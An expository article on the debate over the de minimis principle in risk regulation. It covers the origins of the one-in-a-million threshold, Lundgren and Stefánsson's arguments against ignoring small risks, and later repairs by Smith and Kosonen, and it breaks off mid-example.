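# Lundgren and Stefánsson's case against ignoring negligible risks

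## Rules for ignoring small risks before 2020

Under the de minimis principle, a decision maker may ignore a sufficiently small risk, or at least treat it quite differently from other risks. A risk is small enough if it falls below a threshold, usually a probability such as one in a million. Regulators apply such rules to chemicals, radiation, food and buildings, and most people follow something similar in private life. The philosopher Martin Smith gives the example of a driver who ignores the chance of a fatal crash.

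In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson (2020) argued that a theory of how one should choose should not include a threshold below which risks are ignored. Regulators had by then used such thresholds for about sixty years, and there was a small body of writing on where the threshold should lie and why anyone should respect it.

### From a legal maxim to one in a million

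The term "de minimis" comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, which means "the law does not concern itself with trifles." Whipple, in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, compares this to a police officer letting off a driver for going one mile per hour over the limit. In such cases the harm itself is trivial. Regulators extended the maxim to grave harms, such as cancer, that have a trivial chance of happening. That is a considerable step, because the harm is still grave for anyone who suffers it.

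The threshold of one in a million comes from the regulation of carcinogens in the United States. In 1959, a weedkiller in American cranberries set off a food scare, and the federal health department asked the National Cancer Institute what level of a carcinogen was safe. Two of the institute's scientists, Mantel and Bryan (1961), replied in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* that nobody could answer without first defining a permissible level of risk. They defined "virtual safety" as a risk of one in 100 million and called the definition arbitrary. According to Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, Mantel later said of the choice, "We just pulled it out of a hat." The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the figure in 1973 for cancer-causing drugs given to farm animals. By 1977 it had moved to one in a million, a risk a hundred times higher.

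Regulators had practical reasons to want a cut-off below which they could ignore a risk. Chemists had learned to detect hazardous substances at parts per billion, revealing exposures that nobody would have known about a decade earlier. Carcinogens had also proved common, even in natural foods. Whipple describes agencies that were legally required to regulate whole classes of substances but had too few resources to judge each one.

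In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), the legal scholar Matthew Adler found thresholds for ignoring small risks throughout American regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency did not require an inactive waste site to be cleaned up if it added less than one in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of a person with the highest reasonable exposure. The workplace safety agency did not regulate a carcinogen if the added risk over a working life was well below one in a thousand. Engineers who design a levee for the "100-year flood", the level that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year, ignore larger floods.

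Courts did not always let regulators ignore small risks. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down the FDA's approval of two dyes whose lifetime cancer risks the agency estimated at one in nine million and one in 19 billion. The judges found no exception for tiny risks in Congress's ban on cancer-causing colour additives. Kaurov and Khramtsova (2026), in *Toxicologically Insignificant*, quote them as reaching this result "with some reluctance".

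### What a threshold changes in a decision

Lundgren and Stefánsson use "risk" to mean the probability of an unwanted outcome multiplied by its severity. Regulators often mean the probability alone, as in "a lifetime risk of one in a million".

The standard theory of rational choice has no threshold below which probabilities are ignored. It ranks options by expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is. Suppose a factory manager can fit a cheaper valve. The saving is worth 10 units of utility, but the valve brings a one-in-a-million chance of an explosion that would reduce utility by 5 million units. The expected loss is 5,000,000 × 0.000001 = 5 units, so the cheaper valve is the better choice by 10 − 5 = 5 units. If the factory were beside a town, and the explosion would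 reduce utility by 50 million units, the expected loss would be 50 units and the cheaper valve would be the worse choice, at 10 − 50 = −40. A manager who ignores every probability below one in 100,000 would choose the cheaper valve in both places.

That manager applies a threshold to probability alone, as the philosopher Martin Peterson framed the principle in *What Is a De Minimis Risk?* (2002). Lundgren and Stefánsson report that the risk analyst Joseph Fiksel instead applied the threshold to expected harm in *Toward a De Minimis Policy in Risk Regulation* (1985). With a cut-off of 10 units of expected harm, the manager would ignore the explosion at the remote factory but not at the one beside the town. Fiksel's version thus avoids the most obvious complaint about a probability threshold, that it excludes improbable outcomes even when they would be catastrophic. But the manager has to estimate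 how bad an outcome would be before ignoring it, which is part of the work a threshold was meant to save.

Ignoring a risk also differs from accepting it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects because they expect a larger benefit from a medicine, but Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that this does not make the side effects negligible. The patient has weighed the risk, whereas someone who applies the de minimis principle removes it before weighing anything. At the remote factory, a manager who subtracts 5 units for the risk of an explosion from the saving of 10 accepts the risk, while one who leaves it out of the calculation ignores it. Both buy the cheap valve, but if the saving fell to 3 units, only the first manager would decide against it.

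Early advocates disagreed about which small risks to ignore. In 1979, Cyril Comar of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed that society ignore, for the time being, risks of death of about one in 100,000 a year or less. He made an exception for risks that carried no benefit or were easy to avoid, which he thought society should eliminate whatever their size. Whipple (1987) reprinted Comar's proposal in *De Minimis Risk*, alongside a chapter by Fiksel. Fiksel held that a risk below the threshold was of no concern, however slight the benefits of the activity that caused it. Comar's rule is easier to defend, but it saves officials less effort because they must look into the benefits and avoidability of every small risk.

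### Peterson's search for a definition

Peterson examined three ways of setting the threshold and rejected each. Lundgren and Stefánsson restate his reasons and add some of their own.

On the specific-number view, a risk is de minimis if its probability falls below a stated figure such as one in a million. Peterson asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of exactly one in a million and yet attend to one that is larger by a thousandth of one per cent. Proposed figures have varied, and nothing makes one of them correct. The history of Mantel and Bryan's number supports his objection. The objection shows that the number is a convention, but it does not show that the convention does any harm. Speed limits are conventions too, although Adler gives a reason to distrust the comparison. A police officer can easily check whether a car is doing 55 miles per hour, whereas checking whether a chemical's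 cancer risk exceeds one in a million takes a mathematical assessment. Experts regularly dispute such assessments, and a precise threshold is of limited use when nobody can say with confidence whether a risk falls below it.

On the non-detectability view, a risk is de minimis if science could not establish, even afterwards, whether the harm had occurred. Peterson argued against this view using a case from Hansson's *The Moral Significance of Indetectable Effects* (1999). In this case, three substances each add 0.5 percentage points to the probability of death. Substance A raises it from about zero to 0.5%, B from 1% to 1.5%, and C from 10% to 10.5%.

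Suppose 5,000 people are exposed to each substance. A causes 25 deaths where there would otherwise have been almost none, and investigators can identify the victims. With B, 75 people die instead of 50. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 7, so the increase is visible in the statistics, though nobody can tell which 25 people the substance killed. With C, 525 people die instead of 500, and since chance typically moves that count by about 21, the 25 extra deaths can't be distinguished from random variation. Each substance kills 25 people, but on the non-detectability view only C's risk is negligible, even though it is a one-in-200 chance of death, 5,000 times the usual regulatory cut-off. Adler adds that proof of causation matters most to courts, which deal with deaths after the event. A regulator's task is to prevent deaths, including those that nobody can trace to a cause.

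On the natural-occurrence view, a man-made risk is de minimis if it does not exceed the natural level of the same kind of risk. In *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg describes a stricter version that he and Howard Adler had published in 1978. It requires the man-made exposure to be small compared with the natural one. The reasoning is that life has always been exposed to background radiation and has survived it, so a small addition should not cause worry. Adler suggested using the standard deviation of the background, about 20 millirems a year, as the cut-off for radiation. Weinberg conceded that any such cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

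Peterson replied that some natural risks are clearly not negligible, such as the risk from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Many hazards also have no natural counterpart to compare them with. Lundgren and Stefánsson add that one cannot infer which risks people ought to tolerate from which risks occur in nature. The appeal to survival is weak even without this objection, because a species can survive a hazard that kills one in a thousand of its members.

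Peterson's own proposal keeps a numerical threshold but makes it inexact. He treats "de minimis" as a vague term, like "tall", with clear cases on either side and a band in the middle where no fact settles whether a risk is negligible. Peterson considered a lifetime risk of one in a trillion clearly negligible, and he could explain the long dispute over one in a million by supposing that it lies within the band. This answers the charge of arbitrariness fairly well, but it gives no way to locate the band.

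A fixed threshold also doesn't allow for the number of people at risk. Fiksel had already written in 1987 that thresholds would be fuzzy and would depend on circumstances, and the specialists at the workshop behind Whipple's volume agreed. In the same volume, Joshua Menkes and R. Scott Frey calculated how low each person's yearly risk of death must be for a hazard to cause no more than one death in a thousand years. Among 1,000 people, the limit is one in a million. Among 250 million people, it is about one in 250 billion. American agencies seem to have made a similar adjustment without any formal rule. Two studies in the volume found that they usually regulated lifetime risks above one in a million when the whole population was exposed, but that the threshold for small groups was closer to one in ten thousand. Lundgren and Stefánsson later insisted on adding this kind of context to Peterson's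 definition before arguing against it.

### The case from decision costs

Even a perfect definition of a small risk would not explain why anyone should ignore one. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed disregarding very small probabilities in the eighteenth century, before risk regulation existed. The best argument for doing so in the regulatory literature is that analysis takes time and money, so an agency that studies every trace of every chemical may neglect larger dangers.

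Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, judged that a threshold would do good or at least no harm in most instances. Lundgren and Stefánsson cite him for a condition under which a threshold leads to the same choice as a full cost-benefit analysis, namely that tiny probabilities of harm are sufficiently more expensive to eliminate than larger ones. For example, if a plant can filter out most of a pollutant cheaply but the last traces only at enormous expense, an official who ignores the traces makes the choice that a full analysis would support. If the traces can be removed cheaply, the official misses that remedy. Mumpower also warned that a threshold should be judged by the portfolio of risks that builds up over time, not by how reasonable a single exemption looks. If an agency exempts 100 substances, each of which adds one in a million to the same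 person's risk, that person carries an extra risk of about one in 10,000.

Adler asked whether any moral theory would support a threshold if the decision maker had unlimited powers of calculation. For someone who maximizes expected value, the value of an option splits into two parts for any outcome one cares to name, with p as its probability:

expected value = p × (value if the outcome happens) + (1 − p) × (value if it does not)

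As p shrinks, the outcome gets steadily less weight, but it never drops out, because the formula stays the same. Setting p to zero may give nearly the right answer, but a decision maker who can calculate without time or effort has no reason to use an approximation.

Theories of rights looked more promising to Adler, because it is plausible that one person wrongs another only by imposing a risk above some level. He tested the idea on a thrill-seeker who plays Russian roulette with someone else's life, using a bomb that has a one-in-ten-million chance of exploding. If the bomb kills the victim, the player has surely wronged them, despite the small risk. Driving to work also puts strangers in danger, but Adler held that the benefit of the trip excuses the driver, and one can weigh that benefit without a threshold.

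The remaining argument for a threshold is that actual people have limits. Lundgren and Stefánsson call an agent bounded if it has limited cognitive abilities and imperfect information. Adler emphasizes the limited abilities, because expected utility theory already uses probabilities to account for ignorance. No brain can store even one complete possible history of the world, so analysts have to simplify, and ignoring risks below a threshold is one way to do it. A flood planner can drop the least likely water levels, scale up the remaining probabilities until they add to one, and calculate with fewer cases. An agency can run a quick test of individual risk on every substance and reserve the full analysis for those that fail it.

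The effort saved justifies a threshold only if it outweighs the mistakes the threshold causes. A rule of ignoring every hazard that gives no individual more than a one-in-ten risk of cancer would go too far, and Adler notes that many improbable outcomes can together have a substantial probability. An analyst could test a particular threshold by comparing its results with those of the full calculation, but that requires doing the full calculation, so the test takes more effort than the threshold could save. Adler found no accepted method in decision theory for avoiding this problem. He concluded that some thresholds are plausibly justified for bounded decision makers, but that nobody yet knows how to tell which. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that a threshold, properly applied, does not reduce the effort of deciding at all.

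## The 2020 argument against any threshold

Lundgren and Stefánsson look for flaws serious enough to rule out any threshold below which risks are ignored, whatever its benefits. They therefore set aside the case for thresholds that philosophers base on the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected payoff. They argue that any defensible threshold must vary with context, and that a varying threshold leads either to unacceptable choices or to calculations nobody can carry out. They add that people should not completely ignore even a tiny risk when they can avoid it without giving anything up.

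### Why the threshold must vary

Some writers have proposed ignoring any probability of death below one in 10,000. Among 100 people, a lifetime risk of that size causes 0.01 deaths on average, so probably none of them will die from it. Among a million people it causes 100 deaths, and in a world of nearly eight billion it causes nearly 800,000. Lundgren and Stefánsson think the proposal is obviously wrong for the actual world, but less obviously wrong for a world of a million people. They also test Peterson's threshold of one in a trillion. If 10^20 people faced that risk, about 100 million would die.

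No single probability limit, precise or vague, can therefore apply in every context. Lundgren and Stefánsson cite Fiksel, who likewise wrote that nobody can sensibly call a risk negligible without considering what causes it and who bears it. They amend Peterson's definition to say that a risk is de minimis in a given context if its probability falls below a vague limit that the context determines. Two reviewers objected that this was unfair to Peterson, who may not have meant the same limit to apply to large and small harms. Lundgren and Stefánsson replied that he may well have had context in mind, and that they only wanted to show that the principle is absurd if it ignores context.

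### Local or global application

Once the limit depends on how many people are at risk, someone has to decide which people to count. Lundgren and Stefánsson consider a rule under which a probability of 10^−n is negligible only when at most *m* people face it. Officials cannot ignore the risk for a population larger than *m*, but if they divide that population into groups no larger than *m*, they can ignore it for every group. A defender may welcome this, since a risk arguably should count differently in different settings, but still has to choose the level at which to decide.

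The conflict is easier to see with numbers. Suppose 10 million people live in 10,000 towns of 1,000 each, and a new chemical gives every resident an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. Suppose also that one in a million counts as negligible for groups of up to 1,000. The chance that anyone in a given town dies is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.1%

and each mayor ignores the chemical. Across the country, the expected number of deaths is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10. The chance that nobody dies is about e^−10, or one in 22,000, so at least one death is almost certain. Every mayor has followed the rule, and together they have ignored ten deaths.

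Lundgren and Stefánsson reject local application for this reason. A threshold is meant to let people ignore risks that almost surely make no difference, but a death does make a difference. A threshold on expected harm, which Fiksel favoured, has the same problem. If officials ignore anything below 0.01 expected deaths, they will ignore each town's 0.001, even though the total across all the towns is still ten expected deaths.

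The remaining option is to apply the threshold globally, which requires much more than adding up the risks to each resident. A regulator considering a new chemical would have to estimate its risk to the whole population over time, given whatever else regulators are likely to do, including which other chemicals they will approve. Lundgren and Stefánsson think this is obviously beyond a bounded agent. It may also be beyond a perfectly rational one, because the future may not yet be determined.

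Lundgren and Stefánsson cite in support earlier work on rules that demand caution against a catastrophe only when its likelihood exceeds a threshold. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) imagined a planner who decides which chemicals to allow in farming. Each chemical alone may leave the likelihood of catastrophe below the threshold, while all of them together push it above. The planner therefore can't judge chemicals one at a time as farmers apply for them, and has to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever seek approval for.

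Lundgren and Stefánsson use this argument to answer Adler, who thought a threshold might be worth having because it saves effort. If officials must foresee all later approvals before they know whether a risk is small enough to ignore, they save no effort. If they skip that step, they save effort but may overlook ten deaths. If they may choose freely between the local and the global view, they can reach contradictory verdicts on the same chemical. Lundgren and Stefánsson acknowledge in a footnote that Adler had not defended any particular threshold.

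### Whether expected utility does better

The dilemma counts against thresholds only if some alternative avoids it, and weighing expected benefits against costs does. Suppose each town can buy a filter that removes the chemical. In one of his examples, Adler values the prevention of one expected death at $6 million, so the filter is worth 0.001 × $6 million = $6,000 to each town and $60 million to the country. If a filter costs $500, every town should buy it, and so should the country, for a total of $5 million. If it costs $10,000, no town should buy it, and neither should the country, since the total would be $100 million. The mayors and the national official always agree, because expected deaths and costs both add up across towns. A threshold doesn't guarantee this agreement, because ten thousand risks can each be negligible even when their sum is not.

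In this example, a mayor who maximizes expected utility needs to know only the risk and the cost in one town, not global information. That would change if the chemical became more dangerous in combination with a second one. A regulator who maximizes expected utility would then also have to predict whether anyone will approve the second chemical.

Stefánsson allowed for such interactions. He held that someone who prefers one policy to another on every part should prefer it as a whole, but only if combining the parts does not change how likely or how desirable the outcomes are relative to each other. Without that condition the requirement would be too strong, because a person may reasonably prefer to have a few drinks on each evening of the year and still prefer never drinking to drinking every evening. Stefánsson proved that a threshold rule which allows some trade-offs between catastrophic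 risks and ordinary goods can violate the requirement even when the parts do not interact. The objection is therefore most defensible as the claim that a threshold makes global information necessary in simple cases where expected utility does not require it.

The contrast is weaker in complicated cases. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, grants that many rules of choice give conflicting local and global verdicts, for instance when each action in a series does trivial harm but the harms add up. Adler had also pointed out that no actual person can do the full expected utility calculation. An official with limited time must therefore choose between a rough threshold and some other rough method. The fact that no one can apply a threshold perfectly is a reason to avoid it only if the rough version does worse than the other method, and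 Lundgren and Stefánsson do not compare the two.

A defender could also propose a compromise in which a national official makes one rough estimate of the total risk and gives the towns a stricter limit. To keep expected deaths from the chemical below 0.01, the official would set the limit for each resident at 0.01 ÷ 10,000,000, or one in a billion. If the official expects 100 such chemicals, the limit for each becomes one in 100 billion. The mayors could apply this rule easily, but few risks would fall below the limit, so it would save them little work. Stefánsson conceded that a threshold that varied enough from case to case could escape his proof, but he doubted that such a rule could guide anyone without being ad hoc.

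The lower thresholds that American agencies used for larger populations were a step in this direction. Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, report that the Environmental Protection Agency had suggested lifetime risk limits of one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 for small populations, and of one in 10 million to one in a million for large ones. By the standard of the dilemma, even these adjusted limits are high, because they can still allow a near-certain death. If all 230 million Americans of the time had faced a risk of one in a million, about 230 would have developed cancer, although the true number would probably have been lower because the agencies' estimates were upper limits for the most exposed person.

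### One person's risk and the risk of any death

Lundgren and Stefánsson give "the sure death of a person" as an example of what local application leads people to ignore. The phrase could mean that a particular person is sure to die, or that someone or other is. Only the second is true of the towns, where each resident has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from the chemical. The distinction does not matter to someone who maximizes expected utility, because ten expected deaths are equally bad however the risk is distributed. But a defender of thresholds may hold that what matters morally is the risk each person bears, and that nobody can reasonably complain about a risk of one in a million. Lundgren and Stefánsson cannot answer that defender just by assuming that a sure death is never negligible.

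Still, focusing on individuals doesn't remove the problem. As Mumpower warned, small risks to the same person add up, so local and global application can conflict even for one person.

The town example also depends on which risk the threshold applies to. The mayors may ignore the chemical because the limit of one in a million applies to each resident's own risk. If it applied to the chance that *anyone* in the town dies, every mayor would have to consider the chemical, because that chance is 0.1%, a thousand times the limit. The 10,000 towns together could then ignore at most about a 1% chance of a death, and it would take about three million such decisions to bring the chance to 95%. Public bodies may well make that many decisions over the years, so the dilemma would remain, but it would depend on how risks accumulate over time rather than on how officials divide up a population.

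### Statewise dominance

The remaining argument does not involve adding up risks at all. It applies only to rules under which people ignore small risks completely. Lundgren and Stefánsson compare two options with the same costs and benefits, except that B carries a small risk and A carries none. The world may turn out in one of three ways, s1, s2 or s3:

| Option | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
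| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The numbers only rank the outcomes, so −1 is worse than 1 by some unstated amount. If the probability of s3 is below the threshold, a person who ignores s3 will find A and B equally good. But A is at least as good as B in every state and better in s3, which means that A statewise dominates B. Lundgren and Stefánsson hold that no good rule for handling risk should violate statewise dominance.

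This argument assumes much less than expected utility theory does. Someone choosing between A and B doesn't have to estimate the probability of s3 or say how bad the outcome would be. B has no benefit that A lacks, so they also don't need a view on how to trade small chances of disaster against ordinary benefits, and their reason to choose A is the same however cautious they are.

One reviewer objected that in real life nobody knows for certain that one option dominates another. Lundgren and Stefánsson replied with the case of an analyst who ranks playground paints by their health risks alone, so that a committee can choose between them. One paint contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. The other does not, as far as anyone knows, and is otherwise equally safe. If it is improbable enough that a child with the condition will enter the playground (s3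 in the table), an analyst who applies the threshold will rank the paints as equal. The committee may then pick the carcinogenic one because it likes the colour. The case is realistic because the analyst compares only health risks, and although two paints rarely match in every respect, they can easily match on a single criterion apart from one small risk.

Lundgren and Stefánsson extend the point to safety measures. Someone who ignores a risk completely has no reason to take a precaution against it, even a free one. A free precaution is another case of dominance, but one that costs a dollar is not, because skipping it leaves the decision maker a dollar better off in every state except the disastrous one. Justifying the dollar requires weighing it against the chance of harm. At Adler's $6 million per death, removing a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $6. That calculation is sensible,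 but a defender of thresholds rejects such calculations for tiny probabilities, so the case of low-cost precautions needs support beyond dominance.

A rule can escape the dominance argument by giving small risks some weight. An agency that runs a cheaper test on them, or responds to them with milder measures, can still prefer the harmless paint. Comar's 1979 proposal also escapes the argument, because he made an exception for risks that are easy to avoid. Martin Smith, who defends a different kind of threshold, suggests in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* that one could either accept the tie or break it by expected utility. None of these changes removes the conflict between local and global application.

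### Aven and Seif's defence

Aven and Seif (2022) defended the principle from within risk analysis in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*. They argued that the debate had relied largely on frameworks that describe risk by probabilities. They also considered approaches that define risk in terms of uncertainty, and asked how far these different views of risk could explain the dispute. In their rejoinder, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) quote Aven and Seif's description of the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". They restate the dilemma between local and global application and clarify parts of their argument that the defence had shown to be unclear.

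Lundgren and Stefánsson had already discussed the strength of evidence in their 2020 paper. Suppose one person knows that a coin is fair, while another knows only that a different coin has either two heads or two tails. Both give heads a probability of 0.5, but the first person has much better grounds for that figure. Similarly, an estimate of one in a million may come from decades of data or from a guess. A cautious agency might use a lower threshold for risks estimated by guessing, or refuse to ignore any of them.

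Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the problems they raise recur at every level of uncertainty that has a threshold. Even if decades of data support the one-in-a-million figure for the chemical, the 10,000 towns can still expect ten deaths in total. Even if the analyst is certain that one paint is harmless and the other carries a tiny risk, the harmless paint still dominates. Requiring strong evidence would be an improvement because it would stop officials from ignoring risks they barely understand, but it would not help with well-understood risks that add up.

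The appeal to practice is harder to answer on theoretical grounds. Lundgren and Stefánsson did not examine whether thresholds help working analysts. They hold that de minimis reasoning "has no place in rational decision making", but say only that it is "unclear" whether the principle is of any use to bounded agents. Settling that would require comparing the harm that officials overlook when they use a threshold with the harm they prevent in the time it saves them.

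## Later attempts to repair the threshold

Adler had defended thresholds only as a shortcut for decision makers with a limited ability to calculate. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, argued that ignoring a small risk can be right even for someone who could calculate everything, because counting every possible outcome sometimes leads to the wrong choice.

In one of his examples, many people would refuse to kill an innocent person to spare any number of others a mild headache. The same people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for one friend, although the drive carries a slight chance of killing someone. If every headache counts equally, expected utility theory can accommodate the refusal only by treating a death as infinitely bad. But an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so the drive would also be wrong. The two preferences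 are consistent if the driver may ignore the chance of a fatal crash.

### Dropping improbable outcomes

Smith began with a formal version of the ordinary probability threshold, which he calls de minimis expected utility theory. Someone considering an action A first drops every outcome whose probability, given A, is below a threshold t. They then rescale the remaining probabilities and calculate expected utility as usual:

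DEU(A) = Σ Pr(O | A and φ) × u(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, u(O) is the utility of O, and φ is the condition that none of the dropped outcomes happens.

Smith rejected this version, partly because of the disjunction problem: two outcomes can each have a probability below the threshold while the probability of one or the other is above it. Suppose a homeowner wants to drill into a wall, and one in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in its walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. Drilling therefore has a one-in-20,000 chance of releasing each kind. If the threshold is one in 15,000, a homeowner who lists the two kinds separately ignores both, while one who lists "asbestos dust" as a single outcome has to count it.

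Suppose hanging the painting is worth 1 unit of utility, releasing asbestos is worth −100,000, and leaving the wall alone is worth 0. The first homeowner values drilling at 1 and drills. The second values it at 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 100,000, or about −9, and doesn't. Ordinary expected utility is about −9 on either list. Small probabilities add up here, as they did with the chemical in the 10,000 towns, but no population has been divided, and the two homeowners differ only in how they describe the same wall.

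Listing the outcomes in as much detail as possible doesn't solve the problem. The homeowner could distinguish millions of outcomes by the exact amount and composition of the dust, and each would fall below the threshold, leaving nothing to calculate with. The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach suggested dropping an outcome only if its probability is small compared with that of some other outcome. That rule always leaves at least one outcome, but Smith points out that if all the outcomes are about equally improbable, the homeowner drops none of them and the threshold has no effect.

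Smith also objected that a probability threshold allows deliberate gambles with a life. Suppose an organiser draws a ticket from a barrel containing one marked ticket and a vast number of blanks, and will kill an innocent person if the marked ticket comes up. With enough blanks, a death is less likely than on the drive to the pharmacy, so anyone who may ignore the risk of a crash may also ignore the risk from the lottery. If holding the lottery made the painkillers slightly cheaper, the rule would favour the lottery over the drive. Smith finds this deeply objectionable. But expected utility theory also favours the lottery, so the case won't persuade anyone who accepts that verdict. The disjunction problem is more damaging because expected utility theory doesn't share it.

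### Ignoring abnormal outcomes

In Smith's alternative, probability still determines how much weight an outcome gets, but no longer determines which outcomes a person may ignore. They may ignore an outcome that would be sufficiently abnormal, meaning that it would call for a special explanation given their evidence. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes longer, something must have gone wrong, such as a breakdown. A fatal crash on a short drive also calls for an explanation, because the brakes must have failed or someone must have run into the road. Rare outcomes don't always need one. If a poker opponent happens to beat three of a kind, that is just bad luck, and the marked ticket could come up as easily as any other.

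Smith calls risk in this sense "normic" and calls his proposal normic de minimis expected utility theory. The formula is the same, except that φ excludes outcomes above a threshold of abnormality. Under this theory, people may either ignore such outcomes or count every outcome and maximize ordinary expected utility.

Abnormality comes in degrees, starting at 0 for what is entirely normal, and it does not add up as probability does. To explain why "X or Y" happened, one only has to explain whichever of the two happened. The combination therefore needs only as much explanation as the less abnormal of the pair:

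ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y)

Releasing some kind of asbestos is thus as abnormal as releasing the less abnormal kind, so a homeowner who has to count the combined outcome can't avoid doing so by splitting it into separate kinds. The formula also deals with the lottery. Some ticket coming up is entirely normal, so at least one ticket must have degree 0. Since all the tickets are equally normal, they all have degree 0, and nobody may ignore the marked ticket, however many blanks there are.

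This becomes a weakness when risks accumulate. Smith describes a damaged building whose roof rests on 20 supports and will fall if any one fails. Engineers have tested each support, so a failure would need a special explanation. If each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of collapse is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Yet a collapse is just as abnormal as the failure of one support, so someone thinking of moving in may be free to ignore it. Smith leaves this problem open, but notes that a probability threshold does no better, since one can divide the collapse into many improbable versions.

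Smith's theory removes the conflict between local and global application, but the result is not always welcome. If a death from the chemical would be abnormal enough for every mayor to ignore, the national official may ignore it too, despite expecting ten deaths. If instead it would be entirely normal for someone in the country to die from the chemical, then each resident's death would be normal, as with the lottery tickets, and neither the mayors nor the official may ignore it.

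### The exchange with Lundgren and Stefánsson

Lundgren and Stefánsson raised three objections in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), and Smith replied to each. The first is that the argument from statewise dominance still applies. If the child's condition in the playground example is abnormal instead of rare, the analyst may again rank the two paints as equal.

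Smith defends accepting the tie by arguing that someone who may ignore a state may also treat options that differ only in that state as equal. Alternatively, he proposes breaking the tie by ordinary expected utility, which guarantees that nobody who follows the theory will choose a dominated option. He grants that this takes more work when there is a tie, but ties are unusual and saving effort was never his main aim.

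The guarantee is narrow, because a trivial advantage for the riskier option removes the tie:

| Option | Normal states | Abnormal state |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.01 | −1,000,000 |

If the abnormal state is ignored, A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.01. There is no tie to break, and B is not dominated, so the theory permits B. It would permit B even if the abnormal outcome were a thousand times worse. If that outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, the ordinary expected utility of B is about −999. In the playground example, the tie-break favours the harmless paint when the prices are equal, but a committee could still choose the carcinogenic paint if it were a cent cheaper.

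Smith could reply, correctly, that the committee remains free to use ordinary expected utility, but the objection is to what the theory permits. He could also adjust the threshold so that the committee has to count the cancer risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson answer that a threshold adjusted whenever it gives a bad result doesn't help anyone decide which risks to ignore.

They next object that the theory might let a doctor ignore diabetes, Addison's disease and hypothyroidism, because all three are departures from normal bodily function, even though treatment is cheap and prevents serious harm. Some abnormal conditions are also common, so the theory could let people ignore a probable death. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. If a patient has symptoms of a disease, its absence would also need explaining, so the doctor may have to consider the disease.

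Lundgren and Stefánsson had anticipated this reply and pointed to Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that may cause no clear symptoms at first. Smith imagines booking a trip with no fever, headache or rash and no known tick bite. He thinks a traveller in that position may ignore the possibility of having early Lyme disease, but that finding a bite could change this. His verdict is plausible for one traveller but harder to accept for a health official deciding whether to offer a million such people a cheap test. If an undetected infection is abnormal for each of them, the official may ignore infections that almost certainly exist. If it is normal for someone in the group to be infected, and nothing distinguishes the traveller from the others, then the traveller is not permitted to ignore the possibility either.

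The remaining objection is that extreme radon levels are both more harmful and more abnormal than ordinary ones, so a threshold of abnormality could lead people to ignore the worst cases while still considering the milder ones. Smith again replies that this depends on the evidence. A high level would need no special explanation if someone knew only that building materials release little radon on average, but it would need one if inspectors had tested the materials and found them safe. He accepts that his theory lets people ignore some extremely severe outcomes, and thinks this is correct because the remote chance of setting off a nuclear war should not determine where someone buys groceries.

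The radon reply limits how far the theory can help regulators. If an average does not make an extreme radon level abnormal, it is hard to see how a frequency of one in a million could make a cancer abnormal. Regulators typically state their thresholds as figures like this, without asking whether the harm would need a special explanation.

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith (2025) develops the theory further by replacing infinite badness with scores on several dimensions, an idea he takes from Lee-Stronach. He considers a doctor choosing between three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but may kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have the same expected utility and the doctor may give any of them. With Smith's scores, preventing deaths can take priority over preventing headaches, and the doctor still prefers a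 lower risk of death to a higher one. Abnormality determines which risks count. This makes the position of the threshold even more important, because a risk of death just normal enough to count can outweigh any number of headaches, while a slightly more abnormal one may have no weight.

### Tail discounting

Another repair keeps probability as the test but does not apply it to outcomes one at a time. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, compared several rules for ignoring small probabilities and counted tail discounting among the more plausible. To use tail discounting, an agent orders an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, ignores a fixed amount of probability at each end, rescales the remaining probabilities, and calculates the expected utility. The agent breaks ties by ordinary expected utility.

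This solves the disjunction problem. The two kinds of asbestos are equally bad, so they sit together at the bottom of the range of outcomes, with a combined probability of one in 10,000. If the homeowner cuts a probability of one in 15,000 from each end, a one-in-30,000 chance of asbestos remains. Drilling then has a value of about −2.3, whether asbestos is listed as one outcome or two.

Tail discounting also avoids a violation of dominance that a tie-break can't fix. Kosonen imagines a machine that returns a random number from 1 to 100:

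| Option | 1–49 | 50 | 51 | 52–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

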